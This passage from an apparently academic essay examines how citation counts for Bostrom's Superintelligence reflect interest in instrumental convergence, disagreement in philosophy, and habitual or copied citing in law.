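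People can cite any of these works instead of the book. Askell and colleagues, for example, cite the 2015 paper. Suppose 300 papers mention instrumental convergence, and a third of them cite Omohundro, a third Bostrom's article and a third *Superintelligence*. Every paper cites a source, so there are no hidden citations in Meng's sense, but the book's citation count reflects only a third of the interest in the idea.

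Instrumental convergence also changed when machine learning researchers took it up as a research problem. Bostrom used it to argue that catastrophe was the default outcome. The shutdown problem doesn't require a machine smarter than people, and Turner's theorems don't show what values a trained AI is likely to have, which is Thorstad's objection to them. A researcher can work on either without accepting Bostrom's conclusion, so this work isn't evidence that machine learning researchers agreed with *Superintelligence* as a whole.

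### Disagreement and habit in philosophy and law

High counts in philosophy and law need the same scrutiny. Many of the philosophers who cite Bostrom do so to disagree, and fields differ a lot in how often their citations express disagreement. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (2021), Lamers, Boyack and colleagues searched about 118 million citing sentences, from nearly four million articles in Elsevier journals, for phrases such as "contrary to previous studies". They checked over 3,000 sentences by hand to see which phrases were reliable. According to a 2021 preprint of the study, disagreement appeared in 0.61% of sentences in the social sciences and humanities and 0.06% in mathematics and computer science.

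The tenfold difference is more informative than the rates themselves. If each of the 308 works that PhilArchive lists for *Superintelligence* had one citing sentence, a rate of 0.61% would mean about two disagreements. But a small sample already includes three, by Danaher, by Müller and Cannon, and by Thorstad. The search missed disagreement that didn't use its search terms, and it ignored footnotes, where lawyers put most of their citations.

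The difference suggests that people in the two fields reject arguments in different ways. A philosopher who thinks Bostrom is wrong can publish an article saying so, which adds to the book's citation count, while a machine learning researcher who thinks so will probably just not cite the book. Citations therefore show philosophers' disagreement with Bostrom much better than machine learning researchers'. Sustained criticism still counts as uptake, but philosophy's citations shouldn't be taken as agreement.

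Habit is a bigger problem, because authors can cite a work out of habit without taking up its argument. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) distinguishes substantive citing, where the cited work influenced the author, from rhetorical citing, where the author only wants to persuade readers. Rhetorical citing doesn't require careful reading, and the more citations a work has, the more useful it is for this purpose. A famous book like *Superintelligence* would therefore attract more rhetorical citations than an obscure article with the same argument.

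Law may be especially prone to this. Moed and Garfield found that the share of authoritative works rises with the length of the reference list. They didn't study law, but if the pattern holds there, articles with more than a hundred footnotes will cite many well-known works. Even a careful author can cite a well-known book for the wrong idea, as Chesterman did in a footnote that cites *Human Compatible* for Bostrom's paperclip example.

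In one study that Nicolaisen describes, almost 80% of the misprints in references repeated earlier ones, which suggests that authors had copied the references from someone else's list. Searching for shared misprints in citations of *Superintelligence* could help show how common this copying is in each field. The date 2016 wouldn't be enough evidence, because it could come from a real paperback, but the same misspelt subtitle in ten law articles would be hard to explain any other way.
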